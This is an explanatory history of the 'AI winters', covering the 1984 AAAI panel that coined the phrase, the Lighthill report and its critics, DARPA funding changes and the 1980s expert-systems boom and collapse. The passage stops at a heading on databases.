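# AI winters: the history of AI told as cycles of hype and collapse

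## What the AI winter story says and where the phrase comes from

An AI winter is a period in which funding for artificial intelligence (AI) research and interest in it fall sharply and stay low. Popular histories usually count two. The first lasted from about 1974 to 1980, after the American and British governments cut their support for university laboratories, and the second began in 1987, when a commercial boom collapsed. Each followed a rapid rise in spending and expectations. People today mostly cite this pattern of boom and bust as a warning. Sceptics cite it against short timelines, forecasts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, will arrive within a few years. Investors cite it when they fear an AI bubble, meaning investment at prices or volumes that later earnings cannot justify.

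From the 1950s to the 1980s, most researchers worked on symbolic AI, which uses programs that manipulate symbols by hand-written rules of logic. The boom of the 1980s was based on one branch of symbolic AI, expert systems. These programs apply rules collected from human specialists to one narrow task, such as diagnosing blood infections. Today's AI uses neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples. Most of the field ignored neural networks during the symbolic era. The main early funder was the US defence research agency, called ARPA until 1972 and DARPA afterwards.

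Sources disagree about when the winters happened. EA Forum's *AI winter* gives the usual dates, 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 1993, but cautions that these are the periods "popularly described" as winters. Wikipedia's article also ended the later winter in 1993 when the historian Thomas Haigh quoted it in Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (2023), but by November 2026 its editors had moved the end to 2000. Haigh denies that the 1970s winter happened, and in the next column of the series, Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, he calls the later one a "two-decade slump". Muehlhauser (2016), who read several histories of the field for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, found that they also disagree about when the first winter began. Some historians start it near 1973, while Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook dates "a dose of reality" from 1966.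 The AI researcher Nils Nilsson called roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", which covers nearly all of the supposed first winter.

People date AI winters differently partly because they are tracking different things. One can track money (grants, contracts, sales), people and attention (researchers, students, conference-goers, mentions in print), or technical results (what programs can newly do). The usual account relies mainly on money. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, noted that AI insiders have written most of the field's histories, usually from an American standpoint, and Haigh adds that the insiders organize these histories around shifts in government funding. Haigh suspects that course enrolments, conference attendance and publication counts would look more like "a march toward disciplinary professionalization" than a series of booms and busts.

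The measures can conflict even within a week. Attendance at the main American AI conference rose from about 800 in 1980 to more than 3,000 in 1984, when two thirds of attendees came from outside academia, according to *Machinery of the Mind* (Johnson, 1984). At the 1984 conference, Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, repeated a former student's verdict that it had no content.

People who tell the winter story also tend to make three claims at once: that funding and interest fell, that this happened because researchers had promised too much, and that it will happen again. Each claim needs its own evidence. A government can cut a research budget for reasons unrelated to anyone's promises, and even if overpromising caused two past falls, that does not settle whether a third is coming.

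The prediction is an argument from a reference class, the set of past cases used to judge how likely an outcome is in a new case. Muehlhauser encountered it as the claim that AI has repeatedly been overhyped, so today's projections are probably too optimistic. By his reading of the record, the early researchers of 1956 to 1973 did talk about human-level machines, but the enthusiasm of the early 1980s seems to have been mostly about useful, narrow expert systems. A collection of published forecasts he examined has only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. The failure of the 1980s boom is therefore decent evidence about commercial promises but rather weak evidence about forecasts of human-level AI, since hardly anyone was making them.

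### The 1984 panel

The phrase "AI winter" got into print through a panel discussion at the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Austin, Texas. The AI boom was near its height, and the association was handing out bumper stickers reading "AI: It's for Real". The panel, which closed the conference, was titled "The Dark Ages of AI – Can We Avoid Them or Survive Them?"

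Drew McDermott, a Yale researcher, chaired the panel. In the published transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), he opens with the "deep unease" of people who had been in the field for more than about four years, then sketches a worst case. Within five years, the Strategic Computing Initiative, DARPA's new programme for military AI, collapses because its self-driving vehicles "fail to roll". Japan's Fifth Generation project, a state effort to build intelligent computers, fails and the Japanese government gets out of computing. Every startup fails. Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and the other large companies lose interest. The backlash is so strong that "you can't get money for anything connected with AI", and researchers hurriedly rename their projects.

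McDermott said that "some" already called this the AI winter, and that the phrase had led someone to ask whether "nuclear winter" was what happened when funding for nuclear weapons ran out. The joke referred to a scientific debate of the time over whether soot from a nuclear war would cool the planet.

Later accounts usually leave out McDermott's next sentence, in which he said he did not think the scenario "very likely to happen, nor even a milder version of it." He wanted researchers to discipline themselves and educate the public to keep it unlikely. Haigh judges that events later followed the scenario closely, which may be why people remember the panel as a prophecy.

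Most of the other speakers were no gloomier. Ron Ohlander, representing DARPA, described four possible outcomes: the upsurge could continue unabated, the industry could go through a shakeout and realignment, disillusionment could set the field back four or five years, or McDermott's worst case could happen. He expected the shakeout, with many failures but enough "key successes" to hold people's interest, and thought government funding would hold steady or grow. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University expected at most an "AI dusk", with a somewhat smaller and less fragile bubble.

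A questioner in the audience recalled that DARPA had funded a speech-understanding project from 1970 to 1975, judged it a failure and cut back severely, and was now paying for speech research again with high hopes. Ohlander put the chance of a repeat at "nil". He also said that most of DARPA's AI programme had stayed intact the first time. He knew this only second-hand, as he was not at the agency then, but the claim is surprising from a DARPA official because later histories treat those years as the depth of a winter.

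### How Marvin Minsky entered the story

Marvin Minsky, co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was not on the panel, though many later accounts credit the phrase, or the warning, to him and Schank. The five speakers McDermott introduced were Ohlander, Schank, Chandrasekaran, the science journalist Mitch Waldrop, and John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon University. Minsky's name comes up in the transcript only because Waldrop had just shared a platform with him at a seminar that Isaac Asimov ran in New York state.

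The accounts also attribute to the two men a theory of a chain reaction, in which pessimism among AI researchers spreads to the press, leads to severe funding cuts and ends serious research. Nobody on the panel described this. Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant", and Waldrop doubted that sensational coverage had much effect on serious decision makers.

Old copies of Wikipedia's article show how this version developed. In October 2014, *AI winter* defined the term as the chain reaction and separately said that Schank and Minsky had warned the business community. The January 2021 text kept both statements and added the analogy with nuclear winter. By February 2024, *AI winter* had merged the two statements, saying that Schank and Minsky "described a chain reaction". The footnotes for the chain reaction cite page 203 of Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI, and an encyclopedia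 entry, *AI Winter* (2021), credits the "domino effect" to Crevier and the name to Minsky and Schank. The chain reaction is therefore probably Crevier's summary, which Wikipedia's editors gradually came to attribute to Schank and Minsky, one of whom was not on the platform.

The mistaken claim that Minsky was on the panel may have arisen because he taught a tutorial at the conference, or because a 1984 *Fortune* article, which Muehlhauser quotes, paired him with Schank as a critic of expert systems. There is no proof of either explanation. By November 2026 Wikipedia's editors had replaced Minsky with John McDermott, which is arguably worse, because McDermott spent his time on the panel arguing that disappointment would probably not end funding.

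### Proposed causes of the cycle

The best-known picture of boom and bust is the hype cycle, a curve that the consultancy Gartner has published since the 1990s. On this curve, expectations for a new technology rise quickly to a peak, drop into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climb slowly to a plateau as people learn what the technology is good for. The curve doesn't explain why expectations overshoot. It also has only one trough, so it can produce repeated winters only if expert systems and neural networks are treated as separate technologies that share the name AI.

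In 1984 Schank explained how a bust could come about. Large companies such as Schlumberger, Xerox and Exxon were starting AI groups, but there were too few trained people to staff them. An editor quoted by Johnson put the supply at 25 to 30 new AI doctorates a year. So the companies filled their groups with people who had read a book on the subject, and those groups would produce less than management hoped. The companies' presidents would then complain about their wasted millions to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, well above the DARPA managers who understood the field. Schank granted that the technology might be sound and the staff good, and that the work might simply take longer than anyone expected, but on his account slow delivery was enough to bring on a bust.

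John McDermott considered the expectations customers might hold about what AI systems could do, how much training their builders needed, how often projects would succeed, and how few mistakes the finished programs would make. He could not see how disappointing any of these expectations would end research funding. He thought that as long as some of the systems helped, customers would "become better informed" and try again. An audience member answered that much of the big money was going to the companies whose staff had read the book and taken the tutorial, and that those companies did have high expectations. Another, from a very large company with an AI group of four, said it was choosing modest projects and already trying to drop the term "AI", even though the boom was still under way. Drew McDermott's worst case had included researchers renaming their projects in this way.

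Schank's chain of events explains one episode. It depends on a severe shortage of trained people and on disappointed executives having influence over the government department that funds most of the research. Where companies fund the research themselves, the chain no longer includes a complaint to Washington, so a bust would have to come about some other way.

The roboticist Hans Moravec described a more general pattern to Crevier. Researchers had promised DARPA more than they delivered. They felt that they could not promise less in the next proposal, so they promised more, and the gap widened with every round until some DARPA staff lost patience and wanted to teach them a lesson. Patrick Winston, who directed the MIT laboratory, had said nearly the same in *Fortune* in 1982, in a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces: when funding was hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing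 exaggeration." Winston's account makes scarce funding a cause of the exaggeration, the reverse of the standard story, though both could be true. Haigh attributes the strength of this pressure in AI to the field's dependence on persuading a few rich sponsors that spectacular success was close. The work was concentrated in a handful of laboratories, needed expensive computers, and produced little that could be sold.

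This mechanism predicts that AI winters will recur wherever researchers must keep asking the same sponsor for money with little to show since the last request. It applies less once people pay for AI products.

James Hendler, a computer scientist who worked in the field through the 1980s, thought several causes had coincided. In a 2008 editorial, *Avoiding Another AI Winter*, he argued that expert systems could have become less brittle, but cuts to basic research in the 1970s had left developers with little new science to draw on a decade later. Meanwhile, ordinary desktop computers were catching up with the specialised machines that AI companies sold. Some people at the 1984 conference feared another shortage of research. Schank reported a DARPA representative saying that the agency had more money than there were scientists to spend it on, and researchers talked of "eating our own seed corn"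 as companies hired the people who would have trained the next generation. A coincidence of causes gives no reason to expect a regular cycle, but Hendler warned that neglecting basic research could have the same delayed effect again.

Melanie Mitchell, also a computer scientist, looked for the cause in how people think about intelligence. *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) sets out four fallacies that lead researchers to overconfident forecasts:

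- Taking success on a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. People said this of IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which could do nothing except play chess. The 1982 *Fortune* article had already called this the "first-step fallacy".
- Assuming that what is easy for people is easy for machines, and what is hard for people is hard for machines. Computers beat champions at Go long before a robot could match a small child at getting around a cluttered room.
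- Describing programs in words borrowed from human minds. If researchers name a test "reading comprehension" and a program gets a high score, journalists report that the program can read. Drew McDermott had mocked the habit in 1976, calling such names "wishful mnemonics".
- Treating intelligence as something that happens entirely in the brain, apart from the body. Forecasters who hold this view estimate the brain's computing power and ask when hardware will match it. All three of the human-level forecasts from 1971 to 1992 in the collection that Muehlhauser examined came from this kind of calculation, and two of them were Moravec's.

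Of these explanations, Mitchell's gives the broadest grounds for expecting a repeat, because the errors do not depend on any one sponsor, product or decade. But it predicts more overconfident forecasts, which lead to a winter only if the people paying also conclude that what they got was not worth the money. John McDermott's doubts in 1984 were about that step.

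## 1966 to 1980: the Lighthill report and the disputed first winter

Accounts of what led to the first winter usually begin with machine translation. In 1964 the American government set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), seven scientists chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to find out what its spending on translation programs was achieving. The committee found the programs slower and less accurate than human translators, and about twice as expensive. Its 1966 report recommended basic research in computational linguistics and better tools for human translators. Haigh writes in *Communications of the ACM* that American funding for machine translation then dried up. AI as a whole did not suffer. ARPA had increased Stanford University's allocation in 1965, and in 1966 another large AI centre opened at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), according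 to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of government support for computing.

The list also includes *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book in which Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert worked out what the simplest neural networks cannot do. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose it has two inputs and should output yes only when exactly one is on. The threshold can't be below zero, or the perceptron would output yes with both inputs off. Each weight must exceed the threshold by itself, so that either input alone produces a yes. But then the two weights together also exceed it, so the perceptron wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are on. Extra layers of units remove this limit, but researchers at the time had no good way to train them.

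In January 2021, Wikipedia's *AI winter* article described what followed as the "abandonment of connectionism" (the neural-network approach). By 2024 it listed only "criticism of perceptrons", which is a safer description. Neural networks lost ground to symbolic AI, which Minsky favoured, so the setback for one side of the field was arguably a gain for the other.

### What Lighthill wrote

The central document of the first winter is the British *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). The Science Research Council, which funded university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI grants, and its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion. Lighthill was a Cambridge applied mathematician known for work on fluid flow. Some retellings wrongly attribute the commission to Parliament. Lighthill finished in July 1972, after what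 he described as two months of reading, conversation and letters. The Council published the report early in 1973, combining his text with four commentaries.

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories by motive. Category A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people at specific tasks such as recognising speech or working out the structure of a molecule. Category C, computer-based studies of the central nervous system, used programs as theories of how brains and minds work. Category B, building robots, was a "bridge" between the two. He used "robot" to mean anything that mimics human abilities without doing a useful job, so the category included chess programs and programs that stacked imaginary blocks on a table, as well as machines with arms and cameras.

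Lighthill thought that automation belonged with control engineering, and work on the nervous system with biology and psychology. The two shared some vocabulary, such as "pattern recognition" and "learning", but in his view their aims were plainly different, and if AI consisted of nothing else, the Council could fund them separately. AI was a single field only if the work meant to bridge them produced useful results for both, and Lighthill concluded that it was failing to do so.

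Lighthill was disappointed with the whole field, but more with some parts than others. In automation he found some respectable successes, but ordinary engineering had often done better. One British firm had used classical control methods to build an aircraft landing system with a failure rate below one in ten million. Handwriting recognition still looked "completely out of reach". The AI programs that did work, such as Dendral, which inferred molecular structures from mass-spectrometer data, relied on detailed knowledge supplied by their programmers, in Dendral's case knowledge of chemistry. In psychology, computer models had helped researchers tell workable theories from unworkable ones. Lighthill even saw some promise in neural networks as models of memory and classification, three years after *Perceptrons*. In work meant to bridge the two areas, robots needed large amounts of computer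 time to tell everyday objects apart, and the best chess programs played like experienced amateurs at an English county club. A general-purpose problem solver seemed to him "as remote as ever".

Lighthill also held the field's promises against it. Respected scientists had written to him in 1972 predicting an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines cleverer than people by 2000, and he thought it wise to compare such forecasts with how earlier ones had turned out. This is good contemporary evidence that overpromising damaged AI's reputation, but he treated the predictions as an added embarrassment and explained the disappointments mainly on technical grounds.

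That explanation was the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a program solves problems by trying out sequences of steps, with ten choices at each step. There are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 sequences of three steps, a million of six and a billion of nine. In general, *n* choices at each of *r* steps give *n*^*r* sequences. With ten choices at each step, a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further ahead in the same time. Faster machines would therefore do little for a program that searched blindly.

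The remedy was heuristics, rules of thumb for discarding most of the choices. If a heuristic leaves only two choices worth trying at each step, the same thousandfold increase in speed lets a program search about ten more steps, because 2^10 is 1,024. Lighthill objected that people had to supply the heuristics. He thought that the intelligence in a chess program came mostly from its programmers, and that a program that needed new human knowledge for every subject was not the general intelligence researchers wanted.

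A program by Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, had made some researchers hopeful again. It could converse in typed English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table top, accept instructions and query ambiguous ones. Lighthill praised it at length in a postscript, but pointed out that even a large computer could only just manage slow conversation about this tiny world. He expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat attempts to extend the method to a much wider one.

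Lighthill predicted that AI would split over the next 25 years. Its successful parts would join engineering, psychology and neurobiology, while the "bridge" research meant to link these fields would lose its prestige and then its funding. The published report contains no costed recommendations and leaves out all of his specific comments on British research.

### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, wrote the first and most detailed reply. He kept Lighthill's letter B but made it stand for basic research, the study of what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not animals use them or industry needs them. He argued that this work had produced the programming languages and most of the important ideas in AI, and that without it the rest of the field would run short of ideas and trained people. He also replied that researchers had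 known about the combinatorial explosion for years and that their job was to find good heuristics for it, though nobody could yet say how well heuristics would work.

Sutherland was more critical of Britain, judging much of its basic AI research to be about seven years behind the three main American laboratories. He advised against spending a large sum, such as £1 million, straight away.

Donald Michie, who had founded AI research at the University of Edinburgh, rejected that judgement along with Lighthill's. He complained that Lighthill had not consulted the leading Americans and had listed them in the report's acknowledgements only because he had read their papers. Michie compared the laboratory robot to a wind tunnel. He argued that the bridge between aircraft design and the study of bird flight is aerodynamics, not the building of wind tunnels. AI researchers were trying to develop an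 equivalent theory of intelligence, which Michie admitted was still "at a primitive stage".

Stanford's John McCarthy made much the same objection in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*. Lighthill's categories left out what McCarthy considered AI's main scientific business, the study of how information and problem solving are structured, whether a person or a machine does the solving. He thought the aircraft example was unfair because the landing system relied on radio signals that fixed the plane's position relative to a straight, clear runway. Landing on a dirt strip with cows and potholes would need AI. In *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap* (McCarthy, 1990), he still objected to the classification, which he said had never won acceptance.

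But the review also has a section headed "Did We Deserve It?", and McCarthy's answer was partly yes. He wrote that too many papers reported a program doing something new without explaining how it worked, that inventors of supposedly general methods had published predictions that failed, and that AI had so far been "only moderately successful". Lighthill had made much the same complaints, so the two men disagreed mainly about whether a young science with modest results deserved support for its own sake.

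Roger Needham, of Cambridge's Computer Laboratory, largely agreed with Lighthill and said that AI researchers were taking credit for techniques other programmers had known for years. He called artificial intelligence "a rather pernicious label" for a mixed group of activities, and said the Council should neither cut them off nor favour them as a block. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked in the same school at Edinburgh as Michie, also accepted most of Lighthill's critique, but had some sympathy with Sutherland's case for basic research.

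The BBC filmed a debate on the report at the Royal Institution in London in 1973, with Lighthill facing Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory. Gregory had co-founded the Edinburgh department with Michie and Longuet-Higgins but left in 1970 as relations between them worsened.

### Why the Council wanted a report

The quarrel at Edinburgh may have been the immediate reason for the report. Howe's *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007) says that the Council learned of the discord among the senior staff and responded by inviting Lighthill to review the field. Howe had taken over Gregory's group, so he saw this from inside. Money was also a factor. Edinburgh was pressing for an American computer, the PDP-10, that could run the software used in American laboratories, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) mentions the Council's concerns about costs.

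The historian Jon Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, examined the papers of both Lighthill and Michie. He found that the Council had given this apparently independent report a "preliminary steer", and that Lighthill held throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. Lighthill had once delayed a major paper on aerodynamic noise for sixteen months to rewrite it for engine designers. Given these views, he would probably have been cool towards the bridge category even if its results had been better.

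Agar also sees an irony in Lighthill's classification, which is so like an earlier picture by Michie that Agar thinks Lighthill must have got it from him, directly or indirectly. Michie's picture, in a 1965 report for the Council, showed the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, nervous-system research at the other and a "bridge" marked with a question mark in between.

Haigh goes further, claiming that the Council commissioned the report "with the specific intent of justifying the withdrawal of funding" for Michie's laboratory. His column cites Agar's article, but evidence of a steer does not show that the verdict was decided in advance. The most suggestive document is a 1982 letter, quoted by Agar, in which Lighthill recalled that the atmosphere his report created had let AI at Edinburgh proceed very satisfactorily "while Michie moved to the sidelines". Lighthill was thus pleased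 with the outcome ten years later, but it is less clear whether the Council was aiming for it when Flowers wrote to him in September 1971.

### What British research lost

Edinburgh continued its AI research, as a university committee recommended in 1974, and merged its quarrelling groups into a single Department of Artificial Intelligence. Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex. Michie got a small separate unit, which the University of Edinburgh's *History of AI at Edinburgh* dates from 1973 to 1977.

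Williams (2024) calls the years after the report "a lean time" for British AI and notes that by 1979 the Edinburgh department had only four academic staff. The damage was somewhat less severe than this suggests, because two of the department's researchers, Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin, moved to the university's computer science department that year. Robotics probably suffered most: by 1973 the Edinburgh group had a robot, Freddy II, that could assemble objects from a heap of parts, but robotics is missing from Howe's list of the subjects that dominated the following decade.

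Other work in the department did well. David Warren developed Edinburgh Prolog, a programming language based on logic that later influenced Japan's Fifth Generation project. Alan Bundy showed how a program could reason about its own search for a solution to a mathematical problem. The department also began teaching undergraduates in 1974.

Russell and Norvig's textbook states that the report formed the basis for the government's decision to end support for AI in most British universities. This is misleading about the scale, because Britain had two main AI groups, at Edinburgh and Sussex, and both carried on. Howe does describe a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among the British academic establishment, which lasted a decade, until the Alvey programme brought new money in 1983. But he gives staff numbers and courses, not grant totals, so the size of the financial loss is uncertain. "Winter"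 seems a fair word for what happened to Michie, and perhaps for what happened to British robotics.

### The American cuts

In the United States, pressure on research budgets began earlier and had little to do with AI. In 1969, amid public concern about the military's influence over university science during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Department of Defense to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions. Haigh dates a similar law to 1973 and links it to ARPA's change of name to DARPA. The National Research Council gives 1969, and the agency had already changed its name in 1972, so 1969 is probably the right date for the main restriction. This matters for the standard story because a 1969 limit on all defence research can't have been a response to Lighthill and was hardly a punishment for promises about AI.

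Lawrence Roberts took charge of ARPA's computing office in the same year and set up a formal AI programme with its own budget line. His staff had to justify AI spending to the Defense Department, the administration and Congress, and researchers felt constrained. Yet the Council found that the money going to Carnegie Mellon University, MIT and Stanford did not "diminish much". The agency mainly asked for more interim reports and more tangible results.

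Garvey disagrees, writing in Technology's Stories that ARPA "sobered up" and began to cut AI funding at the start of the 1970s. Annual totals would settle the disagreement, but the Council's tables of federal AI spending start only in 1984. The Council's account of the 1970s comes largely from published histories and interviews with people who had led AI research centres. They would presumably have remembered a collapse in their own funding. The account is also consistent with what Ohlander told the 1984 panel, that most of DARPA's AI programme had stayed intact.

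Some laboratories did lose a lot of funding. Lighthill's report led the Defense Department to set up a panel, the American Study Group, to assess DARPA's AI work. Its members, who included leading AI researchers, raised some of the same questions as Lighthill. Their findings informed George Heilmeier, who later became DARPA's director. The agency moved money from robotics to research with a clear military mission, which hurt SRI in particular because it had committed heavily to robots.

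Speech research is the clearest case of DARPA ending a programme. In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year to it for five years, and intended to follow that with another five-year project. This was a lot for AI. In the 1960s Project MAC, MIT's large computing project, had spent under $800,000 a year on AI, about a third of its annual $2.3 million. So DARPA started one of its bigger AI efforts two years after the Mansfield Amendment.

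Roberts wanted a system that could understand any speaker using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. His advisers proposed 1,000 words, a quiet room, a few speakers and a restricted subject. Five years later, a Carnegie Mellon system called Harpy came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had settled the details of the tests at the start, and some DARPA managers concluded that the programme had failed. The agency never funded the programme's second five years.

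Speech recognition fared better than the programme. IBM kept working on it, and Dragon, another Carnegie Mellon program from the same project, pioneered statistical methods for continuous speech. Dragon's creators later founded the company that sold the leading commercial speech recogniser of the late 1990s.

### Haigh's case against a first winter

Haigh's evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500, although the intervening five years are supposed to be the coldest part of the first winter. Membership grew about 23% a year in that period, compared with roughly 19% a year before the Lighthill report. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% from 1969 to 1978, so SIGART's growth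 was not just a side effect of more people working with computers. By 1978, one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

He also looked at Google's Ngram Viewer, which tracks how often a phrase occurs in a large collection of printed works. Use of "artificial intelligence" stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, supposedly a golden age, then recovered by 1970 and rose steadily until 1980. The membership figures are better evidence, because books attacking AI also raise the phrase's frequency, and several were published in these years.

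Neither count measures funding. Joining an interest group costs little, and SIGART's bulletin described part of the AI community as people in other fields who thought the research might be relevant to them. If total funding had stayed level while the number of researchers rose as fast as the membership, money per researcher would have fallen by almost two thirds, and many researchers would have felt poor even as the field grew. The figures also provide little information about Britain.

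An AI winter requires both interest and funding to fall, and in the United States interest plainly rose. Researchers founded the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in 1979, near the end of the supposed winter. American funding shifted towards military applications and away from robotics and speech, but nobody has shown that the total fell sharply and stayed down. On this evidence, Haigh is probably right that there was no general first winter, though his figures cannot rule out a winter in funding alone.

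Haigh suspects that the belief in a 1970s winter comes more from online summaries than from scholarly history, but he sees why insiders might remember one. Any slowdown at DARPA most affected a few famous laboratories, whose staff and graduates were the most likely to give keynote talks and write memoirs. The main international AI conference had nearly 1,000 registrants in 1977, and six of its nine invited papers came from Minsky, McCarthy, Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon, two of Simon's former students and a student of one of those two. The best-known recollections of the period come from the same circle. Moravec, who described the escalating promises to DARPA, was at Stanford in the 1970s, while Winston ran the laboratory at MIT.

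## 1980 to 2010: the expert-systems boom and the collapse that followed

The slump that began in the late 1980s, which even Haigh counts as a real winter, followed a boom in expert systems. The favourite example of these systems was XCON, also known as R1, which checked and completed customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a large American computer manufacturer.

### How XCON worked

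DEC let its customers choose their own parts, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. A typical machine in its VAX line had about 90 components, and orders often left out something the machine needed. DEC had tried and failed several times to automate the checking with ordinary programs. In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon offered to build a prototype. The manager in charge wanted to believe it would work but was unwilling to pay for it.

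An expert system stores its knowledge as separate if-then rules. Roughly translated into plain English, one of XCON's rules was that if the order contains an unassigned disk drive with two ports, and two controllers of the right type have nothing attached to them, the program should connect the drive to both. Another part of the program, the inference engine, repeatedly compares the rules with the current state of the order, chooses one whose conditions hold, and carries out its action. A subtask is finished when none of its rules apply any longer.

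In *The Formative Years*, John McDermott describes how he got the rules from people at DEC. He spent several days with an engineer who had already broken the task into parts, then worked through two manuals. Three months of work produced about 250 rules, enough for simple orders. He then ran harder orders and asked DEC's specialists what was wrong with the results. For each mistake, he found the rule responsible and either changed it or split it into two rules for different situations. By September 1979 the program had about 750 rules. He was surprised that the special cases had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task. Six specialists then checked the program's work on 50 real orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. DEC began using it regularly in January 1980.

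John McDermott (1980), in *R1*, counted 772 rules in XCON in June 1980. Of these, 480 dealt with configuration, and the rest held the general knowledge needed to apply them. Histories often say that XCON started with 480 rules.

At each of roughly 1,000 steps, XCON had about three possible ways to continue, so a blind search would have led to Lighthill's combinatorial explosion. XCON hardly searched at all, because its rules nearly always identified an acceptable next step. This answered Lighthill's objection, but it supported his complaint that people had to supply the intelligence. The task was also unusually suitable. DEC's older PDP-11 line had more than ten times as many components and vaguer constraints, and John McDermott thought DEC would probably never have adopted the program if he had started there.

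DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, according to Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM. Other accounts give $40 million as the total over six years, which would be less than $7 million a year. The annual figure is almost certainly the right reading, because Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, from the late 1980s, puts the savings from XCON alone at $25 million a year. Still, these figures are probably DEC's own estimates, and companies of the time made some remarkable claims. An industry analyst recalls in Software Memories' *AI memories* that a United Airlines speaker told a small conference in 1984 that a flight-pricing system was earning the airline over $100 million a year. The analyst assumed the speaker had misspoken, but others in the room took the figure seriously.

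### Where the money came from

In 1981 the Japanese government set aside about $850 million for the Fifth Generation project, which was supposed to produce computers that could hold conversations, translate and reason. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who had led the work on Dendral, campaigned to present the project as a threat to the American economy. He wanted "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future".

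Other governments responded with their own programmes. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion. DARPA promised Congress direct military applications, including self-driving vehicles, and assumed that existing AI methods would be ready for large-scale use once computers improved. Britain's Alvey programme had £350 million. AI received only part of this money, because both programmes also paid for work on chips and other computing research.

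Private investors followed. The AI researcher Peter Hart, who co-founded one of the new companies in 1983, remembered start-ups appearing at "what seemed like one a week". Feigenbaum co-founded three. Two companies grew out of MIT to sell Lisp machines, expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, the programming language most American AI researchers used. By 1985 corporations were spending more than $1 billion on AI, mostly on their own AI departments. The start-ups' demonstrations could be modest. One analyst recalled that the standard demonstration at Teknowledge, one of the best-known expert-system companies, was a wine adviser with about 40 rules.

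### Why the boom ended

The market for Lisp machines collapsed first. By about 1987, ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems could run Lisp as well as many of the specialised machines, for much less money. Many customers then stopped buying Lisp machines without giving up AI. Sun said that about 5% of its revenue came from the AI market, according to Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), a review in a newsletter for managers and developers of expert systems.

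According to the same review, companies that used expert systems were growing more confident, although several software vendors had gone out of business in 1987 and 1988. This complicates the usual account of a market that died in 1987. Cutter Information Corp. estimated that American sales of the larger tools for building expert systems, which ran on workstations and mainframes, rose from about $34.5 million in 1988 to $52 million in 1989. The newsletter had an interest in reporting good news, admitted to a "less than scientific methodology", and had overestimated the previous year's growth. Even so, its figures suggest that the bust hit suppliers before it hit users. In Britain, the Lisp-machine collapse probably mattered little to business. Drawing on a survey for the Alvey programme, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that most working systems were simple and that British software for personal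 computers dominated the market.

Upkeep was a more lasting problem for expert systems. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that XCON had 6,200 rules, that it was becoming steadily harder to modify, and that about half its rules changed every year. That is roughly a dozen rule changes every working day. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. DEC could afford them. Even at a generous $200,000 each, they would have cost about $12 million a year, well below the savings DEC claimed. Firms had bought expert systems to replace scarce experts, but maintaining the systems required AI specialists, who were also scarce and whose wages had risen as a result. A company with a smaller problem to solve could not justify a team like DEC's.

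Expert systems were also brittle. Their rules covered only the situations that somebody had thought of, and they had no common sense to fall back on, so they could fail badly on unusual inputs. But brittleness may not be the main reason companies gave them up. In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) used a telephone survey to trace systems from a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications. By 1992 companies had abandoned most of them or let them fall into disuse, while about a third were thriving. Gill traced the losses mainly to users who never accepted the systems, developers who left, difficult handovers from development to maintenance, and changed priorities, not to technical or economic failure. The catalogue would tend to miss projects that failed early, so this evidence helps more to explain why working systems disappeared than why others never worked.

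DARPA withdrew for its own reasons, which included both unmet promises and a new official's view of which technology would matter next. Speech recognition progressed well under Strategic Computing, but other projects disappointed, and federal budget cuts added to the pressure. Jack Schwartz, who took over the agency's computing office in 1987, regarded expert systems as little more than clever programming and cut AI funding deeply. At the end of that year DARPA dropped its autonomous land vehicle. It then shifted its computing research towards high-performance machines for numerical problems.

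### The comparison with databases

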